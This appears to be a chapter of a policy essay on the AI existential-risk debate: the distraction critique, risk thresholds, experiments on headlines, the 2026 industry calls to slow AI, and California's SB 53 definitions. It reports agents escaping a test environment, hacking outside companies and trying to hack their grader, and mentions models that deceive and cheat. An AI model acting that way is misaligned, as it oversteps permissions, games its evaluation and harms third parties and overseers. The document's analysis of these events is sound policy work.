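The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they said the real harms were the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products. Their claim that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" was unfair, because the letter proposed liability rules and the watermarks they supported.

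Alex Hanna, a researcher at the institute Gebru founded, and the linguist Emily Bender responded to the extinction statement in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers of wages, and said that company research was misdirecting regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" had already argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

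These critics make at least four claims: that the danger is not real, that present harms are more urgent, that the warning benefits companies, and that it diverts attention. Any one of these could be true even if the others were false.

Hanna and Bender thought the danger was not real, largely because they thought language models understood nothing. They compared the models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and said nobody could test OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data. This argument is much weaker now that AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, since those proofs could not have been in the training data. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) objected instead that nobody had observed an AI that kept improving itself without human help, sixty years after the mathematician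 I. J. Good described machines that would design ever better machines. That is a reason to doubt that disaster is imminent, but a forecast can be right before anyone observes the harm, as the 1974 warning about ozone loss was.

The claim about urgency can hold even if the danger is real. Margaret Mitchell, who also worked on "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring the harm already being done was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Her objection is partly about who is harmed by waiting, which no estimate of extinction risk can settle. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that anyone worried about catastrophe should also compare AI with other grave threats, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections.

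The claim that warnings serve companies is about motive, and a self-interested warning can still be correct. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender repeated the claim in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies point to distant dangers to hide environmental damage and the exploitation of labour.

Some diversion of resources is justified if the danger is real and people can reduce it, but any money spent on an unreal danger is wasted. According to Jecker and colleagues, the philosopher William MacAskill concedes that longtermism, which gives priority to the distant future, favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. Measurement can show whether resources are being diverted, as one side complains, but it cannot settle which side is right about priorities.

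Some evidence suggests that the dispute is mainly about whether the danger is real. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, paired optimistic ones with pessimistic ones, and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causation, and seldom about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

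Values may still matter to the dispute over distraction. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, and someone who campaigns against biased software may be neither. Speakers also left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. The method is therefore least reliable on values, where Bristow and colleagues found a lasting difference between the two research communities.

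### Price's lower bar for worse disasters

The philosopher Huw Price thought that *Nature* had overlooked a basic rule of safety. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) states that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already follow this rule when they examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse.

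The rule follows from expected value. Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss of *L*, and that investigating the danger would prevent it but use resources worth *c*. Investigation is worthwhile if the disaster's probability is greater than *c* ÷ *L*, so making the disaster a thousand times worse lowers this threshold by a factor of a thousand. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk need much stronger evidence than people who want to discuss it. He says *Nature* cannot have had such evidence, and that many leading AI researchers share the concern.

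This is a good reply to a headline telling people to stop talking, but a weaker one to someone who would discuss extinction and still spend most of the money on present harms. An unnecessary medical examination or research project costs little, but a long halt to AI development could cost a great deal. That makes *c* much larger and raises the threshold for acting. A halt might also create new dangers, as Manson argued about precautions in general, and the rule would require us to take those seriously too.

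Price's examples show how hard it is to decide what level of risk is acceptable. He discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. But if the acceptable risk fell in proportion to the number of lives at stake, NASA's target for seven people would become about one in 114 trillion for eight billion people. Nobody could show that either AI or a ban on AI meets that standard.

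The aviation figure also leaves the unit unclear. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so a risk of one in ten million per flight still means several serious accidents a year. An AI developer would need to know whether the limit applies to each model, each release or each year of use.

Price considers the objection that his rule leads to Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough threat justifies any demand. He grants that the worry is reasonable, but answers that we can rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities they claim for AI are "very far from tiny". He supports the second point with a 2021 survey, but its respondents worked on long-term risks from AI, and few of them would have chosen that work if they had thought the danger negligible.

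His second answer doesn't depend on that survey, though. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is about one in 260, far higher than the chance that a mugger will keep his promise. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no such estimate is reliable, a high estimate does little to distinguish the warning from a mugger's promise, because a mugger could also claim to be 10% likely to keep it. The case for heeding the warning then depends on expertise. The *Challenger* engineers had worked on the seals they warned about, whereas AI researchers know how to build models but have no special knowledge of how a society would respond to a dangerous one. Price acknowledges that the link between the experts and the risk is less direct for AI.

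*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) proposes a stricter test. Before we let a tiny probability of an enormous loss sway us, we should be confident that the probability is at least a certain size, and we should look for other hypotheses that score as high or higher. The second requirement helps set priorities because it compares dangers with one another, whereas Price's slogan applies to each danger separately.

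### Testing distraction with headlines

The usual explanation of distraction is that attention is limited. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay, argues that people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from each other about what matters. Public debate may therefore settle on one danger at the expense of the rest. Warnings about extinction could also plausibly have the opposite effect, by making readers more suspicious of AI in general, including its use in hiring.

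Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose a convenient one afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

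Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

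The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The P values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, because testing dozens will produce some differences by chance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

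| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only one of the seven results suggests a distraction effect. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value just above the usual threshold for significance. Study 3 was larger and did not replicate this fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely among Americans. Study 3 had no British participants,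 so it cannot rule out a larger effect in Britain.

The only clearly significant result was in Study 1, where reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of distraction. The effect was weaker in Study 3 and no longer significant after adjustment, so Hoes and Gilardi were right to claim only that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction.

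The ratings do not directly test limited attention, because a participant can give every danger a ten, while a legislator with one free afternoon or a foundation with one grant has to choose. The ratings also cannot show how much worse people thought one outcome was than another. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate harms, which is hard to take literally, since it would mean that human extinction would matter about as much as biased software. The experiments measured the effect of a few headlines on people who had already lived through a year of warnings, so they provide little evidence about the effect of that year.

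Hoes describes the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but leave open how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

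### What the public thinks

Large majorities of Americans say they worry about AI and human survival. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

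The survey questions differ too much to show whether concern has grown since 2023, and they don't ask people to choose between dangers. Someone who agrees that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority may still care more about losing a job. Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, but people can answer "too fast" because they fear extinction, unemployment or both.

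News coverage has not concentrated on extinction either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news articles with academic papers on AI risk and finds that journalists give more weight to tangible effects on society, such as economic and environmental harm, criminal misuse and misinformation. But comparing news with academic papers can't show whether present harms would have received more coverage without the 2023 warnings.

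### Laws, grants and research time

The distraction hypothesis matters most for institutions, where the evidence is much thinner. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument in two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
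2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings of extinction do. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone discussed AI, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did in February 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures. On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention to one danger can increase attention to others, though they accept that some trade-offs are likely.

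Their evidence on legislation comes from a short period. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, but he signed a narrower one the following year. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job loss as well as the most powerful models. When President Trump revoked it in January 2025, he ended protections against both kinds of harm. These events don't fit a simple contest in which one side gains what the other loses.

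Britain is a better example for the critics. It hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023 at which three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global threats, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. But Britain's AI Security Institute later stopped working on bias to concentrate on security. One subject displaced another within an agency, though this is weaker evidence of the effect of extinction warnings.

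Swoboda and colleagues list four effects in the first premise of the argument they reconstructed, but they leave out competition for limited money, researchers or official time, which is the mechanism critics such as those in Noema describe. Refuting the four effects therefore doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

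Grants are a more direct test of competition for money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after both warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present effects on rights, work and democracy. This is strong evidence against a sudden collapse in funding. But Coefficient Giving expects to spend about six times as much on AI safety in 2026 as in 2024, so work on present harms could receive more money but a smaller share of the total.

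El Louadi lists "resource misallocation" among the observable consequences of existential-risk talk but compares no budgets. Counting only grants for AI ethics could miss a diversion of resources because, as Thorstad points out, the money and effort spent on existential risk might otherwise go to poverty, global health or climate change.

*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares research on algorithmic bias with research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, a speculative topic other than extinction. It finds similar numbers of publications on the two topics but large differences in funding and policy influence. It states that these findings do not prove that one topic displaced the other.

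*Brainrot* (2026) argues that researchers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of skills from relying on it, and suggests other reasons why some harms get little attention. Companies work on the risks that the law requires them to address, because they could otherwise be fined or lose access to a market. Academics tend to follow the companies, which have most of the money and computing power and hire many of the best researchers. The paper leaves measuring these influences to later work. If they are strong, a harm that no law covers would probably stay neglected even if nobody had ever warned of extinction.

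## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and the authority behind them

Three years after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, several of them asked governments for rules that would slow their own work. They know more than almost anyone about the systems they warn about, but they also stand to gain or lose a great deal from the rules they propose.

### From a letter to a waiting period

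The main worry behind the calls was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 4 June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and called for a mechanism for laboratories worldwide to pause together. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face.

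A week later, employees of the main AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. They wrote that AI research might soon be automated and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a slower pace. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatories did not specify when that would be. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

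Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, soon decided that the time had come to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

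Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that those governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. At the end of September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that eleven weeks after the essay, still no new laws had passed.

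On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a law should contain:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.
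- The government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". VandeHei and Allen report that on the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

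Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving AI.

A slowdown mainly delays benefits, whereas the dispute over distraction was about present harms. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own forecast some people will die because of a delay. Counting only people now alive, Bostrom's reasoning implies that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. If the risk is one in ten, as Ord estimates, removing a tenth of it would be more than enough. The superforecasters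 put the risk at only 0.38%, so even a delay that removed all of it would not meet Bostrom's threshold.

### Which forecasts outsiders can check

Amodei's argument combines several forecasts, and some are much easier to check than others:

| Forecast | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| AI is speeding up AI research and will soon do so much more | Progress in released models, but little of the research inside companies |
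| Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could take over the internet | The July attack and models' hacking skill in tests, but not how future swarms will behave |
| An extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk | Very little until researchers have used the time |
| If democracies pause, authoritarian states will build powerful AI first | How far Chinese models are behind, but not how China would respond to an offer |

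The companies' own evidence on acceleration is mixed. Google DeepMind's statements conflict. Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of code written by AI, which does not establish how fast research moves because the remaining 20% may contain most of the difficult work.

The July attack is better evidence, because it affected companies other than OpenAI, and because Amodei could cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group. Amodei extrapolates the botnet from that attack. Unlike many warnings about AI, the forecast has a date, but it concerns what a swarm "could be capable of". If nothing has happened by September 2027, Amodei could still say that such a swarm was possible or that precautions had prevented it. The forecast would be easier to check if it named a test, such as seizing control of a large simulated network, and gave the probability that a swarm would pass.

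The value of extra time is even harder to establish. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers could usefully spend another year or two learning how to prevent it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years. Neither side can demonstrate how long the work will take, because the problem is still unsolved.

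Embedded evaluators would let outsiders check some of what they now take on trust, including whether research is accelerating. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators would have much effect. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that the government can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors. That was a fair criticism of Anthropic's voluntary commitment in September, but the law Amodei outlined in November would give the government power to act on what evaluators found.

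### How much time the measures would buy

In the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland reports, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay affects one training run, while the rest of the company's research continues. Presumably the model that starts training in January will benefit from improvements that would not have been ready in November.

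A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The table shows the estimated delay to three milestones. The first two columns are Lifland's figures, and the third is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
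|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the wait adds so little time because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months. Amodei's proposed law would allow that, since an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

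Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. The model also has to assume how much AI will speed up research, which outsiders can't observe. Even so, the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 for the six-week delay to gain a year. The delay could still be useful if Anthropic spends the six weeks improving its security and safeguards, a benefit the estimates don't measure.

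The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the danger calls for much more. He had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

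### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, objected for the opposite reason, calling the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses that make many small, specialised models cannot.

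Whether Sacks is right depends on whom the law covers. A law that applied only to the few companies training the most powerful models would cost small businesses nothing, though it would still make it harder for a new company to join the leaders. VandeHei and Allen report the reply that small models are dangerous too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. That may be true, but a law addressing that danger would cover many of the businesses Sacks wants to protect, so the reply strengthens his objection.

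In September Sacks had asked why the companies needed anyone's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). The usual answer is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two companies both prefer a slow race to a fast one. If one slows down alone, the other takes its customers, so both keep racing. A law that binds both solves the problem. The companies can't easily solve it themselves. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

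This answer explains why a sincere company might want a law, but also why an insincere company in the lead might want one, because a limit on the pace of development makes it harder for others to overtake. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf was willing to grant that the concern was genuine, but noted that it had not led Anthropic to delay the sale.

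### When an interested warning is evidence

A company's warning can be true even if the company stands to gain from it. But the more likely the company would have been to give the same warning if there were no danger, the less an official can learn from it.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI needs slowing down, and hears a warning from one of two sources. With invented figures:

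- An independent scientist would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The warning is 4.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the official's estimate from 10% to 33%.
- A company that would profit from regulation would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. Its warning raises the estimate only to about 11%.

The company's warning is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but it is not a reason to think AI is safe. The official needs other evidence, such as test results that others can repeat.

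A company's warning is more informative if the company also makes a sacrifice that it would probably refuse to make if it were not worried. Suppose a worried company would make the sacrifice 60% of the time and an unworried one 30% of the time. Seeing a company make it would then raise the estimated probability that the company is worried from 10% to 18%. The question is whether Anthropic's sacrifices are large enough, compared with what it might gain, to distinguish a worried company from an unworried one.

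The six-week delay and the 14-day wait have real but small costs. Anthropic has also pushed back its release schedule for frontier models, which probably costs it more because customers pay for new models. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does so but adds that at other times it doesn't.

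The content of the proposed law is better evidence against the charge of capture. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants individual states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have complied with the law. A company designing regulation for its own comfort would probably ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits. But a proposal places no burden on a company until it becomes law, and with the White House opposed, a company could ask for strict rules without much fear of getting them.

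The gains are uncertain too. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the waiting period. Investors may have thought regulation would protect the leading company, or they may have expected a longer delay and been relieved. The warnings seem to have harmed the companies in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that officials had come to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability".

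### Forecasts that attract money and allies

Sociologists have studied how such forecasts affect audiences, and critics of the AI companies often draw on their theories. To turn one of these theories into an objection, a critic has to name evidence that we would see if a warning were self-serving but not if it were sincere.

The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about a future technology affect what people do now. If enough people believe a technology is promising, it attracts investors, skilled staff and political support, which make success more likely. Moore's law worked partly this way. A warning can have the same effect as a promise, because anyone who says that AI could soon take over the internet is also saying that it could soon be very powerful.

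If the companies were warning in order to raise money, we would expect them to warn most strongly when they needed it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's call in June came days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The September essay also came before the sale. But the July attack is a possible innocent explanation for that essay's timing, and Amodei repeated the warning, accompanied by a delay, after the shares were on the market. The dates are therefore consistent with either a financial motive or an innocent one.

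*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes a kind of hype that lasts because its promises are too far off for anyone to check. This suggests that a forecast's date is a clearer test of hype, since a forecaster who wanted to avoid being proved wrong would choose a distant or vague one. Amodei's warning about a botnet fits the description poorly because it can be checked within a year, although its wording leaves room for excuses. His promise that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years fits better. The charge of hype therefore counts more against the benefits he forecasts than against the danger.

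Successful warnings about real dangers also attract money and allies. Molina and Rowland's forecast led to years of funded research on ozone and eventually to a treaty. The sociology of expectations explains how a forecast gains influence, but it applies equally to true and false ones.

### The future that companies describe

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring, and that institutions support and repeat in public. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in 2009 by comparing how the United States and South Korea presented nuclear power. Such a picture can give a group authority by making one possible future look like the only one and that group look like its natural leaders.

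Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applied this to two essays from 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and found four moves in both:

- The writer disclaims the role of prophet, then makes sweeping prophecies.
- Advanced AI appears as the next stage of history and not as the result of decisions by companies and investors.
- The writer admits that there are risks, but the admission changes nothing in the argument.
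- The future depends on the companies building AI, though the writer hardly mentions that they are businesses.

Amodei criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets leading people to salvation, then forecast a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett thinks two rival companies with different cultures made the same moves because they occupy the same position.

The 2026 essays are a good test of this theory because Barkett did not use them to form it, and they fit it only partly. Amodei's admission of risk now changes his conclusion, since he asks for a slower pace and for government to have the power to block his own company's models. Barkett also wrote that futures in which AI develops at a different pace "simply do not appear" in the earlier essays, but pace is the main subject of the new ones. Amodei says outright that the size of the danger depends on people's choices.

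The claim to be indispensable has become more explicit. Amodei writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that a careful company could make AI less dangerous than it would otherwise be, and that its example has more influence if it leads the field. Both a self-serving executive and a sincere one would say this, since a sincere one who thought the company made the world more dangerous would presumably close it. Outsiders can't tell from the claim which kind of executive is speaking, so they should ask for evidence that competitors have copied Anthropic's precautions.

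Barkett proposes requiring companies to present their interests openly as interests. Selling shares makes them do this to some extent. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic saw a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Amodei can consistently expect such a market and favor a slower pace of development, but a legislator who has read only the essays has seen part of what the company says about its future.

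### Prediction as power

A prediction can be the kind of power play that Véliz describes in *Prophecy* when it makes resistance look pointless. Amodei's warnings fit this description poorly because he asks people to change the future he warns about, but his forecast that a pause is infeasible fits it much better. If the heads of the leading companies all say that nobody can stop AI development, officials have less reason to try, and the forecast may come true because people believed it.

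A sincere forecaster might behave differently from a self-serving one, since the sincere one should welcome an attempt to find out whether China would agree to slow down. In the plan Lifland describes, the United States would pause its own AI research to show China that it was serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. A pause might give China time to catch up, but it would replace a prediction about Chinese policy with evidence. Amodei does favour talks with China on safety. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which leaves that judgement with the company.

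The forecasts may also have unintended effects. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives, because people act on what they think is coming. An announcement that American companies are close to automating AI research could persuade other governments to negotiate or to speed up their own AI development.

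### Prophets and criti-hype

In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) compare AI leaders with the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. They use methods from biblical scholarship to analyse posts, interviews and books by well-known figures in AI, and find a recurring pattern in which someone with special insight sees a catastrophe coming and offers a way to survive it. They think speakers follow this pattern without meaning to and gain authority from it. They also say stories of doom seem to attract investment, and give the example of Elon Musk, who warned of "civilization destruction" while planning his own AI products.

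The comparison with prophets is a weak objection to the warnings because it is hard to think of a serious warning it would not fit, including the one about ozone. It fits Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, though neither runs an AI company. It even fits people who deny being prophets, since the biblical Amos denied it too. A prophetic warning can also be correct. Amos foretold disaster for the kingdom of Israel, and the Assyrians later destroyed its capital. The comparison is more useful as advice to audiences. Lagerkvist and colleagues note that an executive's ordinary remark about what "we'll see in the coming years" sounds like a vision only because of who is speaking.

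Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a promoter's exaggerated claims but presents them as frightening instead of wonderful. He was writing about academics and journalists, who can build careers on such criticism while helping to advertise the product. His objection succeeds when the technology can't do what its promoters claim, as with grey goo, but it is weaker against a warning about agents that have already broken into companies.

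People who repeat the 2026 forecasts still risk criti-hype. A campaigner who cites Amodei's botnet as a reason for regulation, without looking for evidence beyond his essay, is taking a company's word for how powerful its technology will be. Campaigners can avoid this by citing the July attack.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

People outside the AI companies are also giving these warnings, which weakens what would otherwise be a very strong argument from interests. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio has worked mainly in universities. Häggström and the AI Futures Project want much stricter limits than the companies have proposed. People who have warned about AI for years have reputations to protect, which is also an interest, but they don't gain from rules that favour one company over another.

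VandeHei and Allen report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Many of these employees presumably own shares that would probably lose value if training stopped, so some appear to be arguing against their own financial interests.

Independent people don't all agree, though. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no stake in AI companies as a group, and their median estimate of extinction risk was far below that of the experts. Outsiders also depend on the companies to learn what the latest models can do. Hinton can judge whether a machine might in principle escape human control, but he can't see whether research at Anthropic has accelerated since the summer. Officials need evaluators who can check this in the company's records and publish what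 they find without its permission.

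## Catastrophe thresholds in Californian and European law

Companies that build frontier models already have some legal duty to tell officials about the dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act both make the risk of an AI catastrophe a legal category and impose duties before any catastrophe has happened. Neither law requires anyone to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

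### What counts as catastrophic in California

Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of these results in a single incident:

- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
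- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

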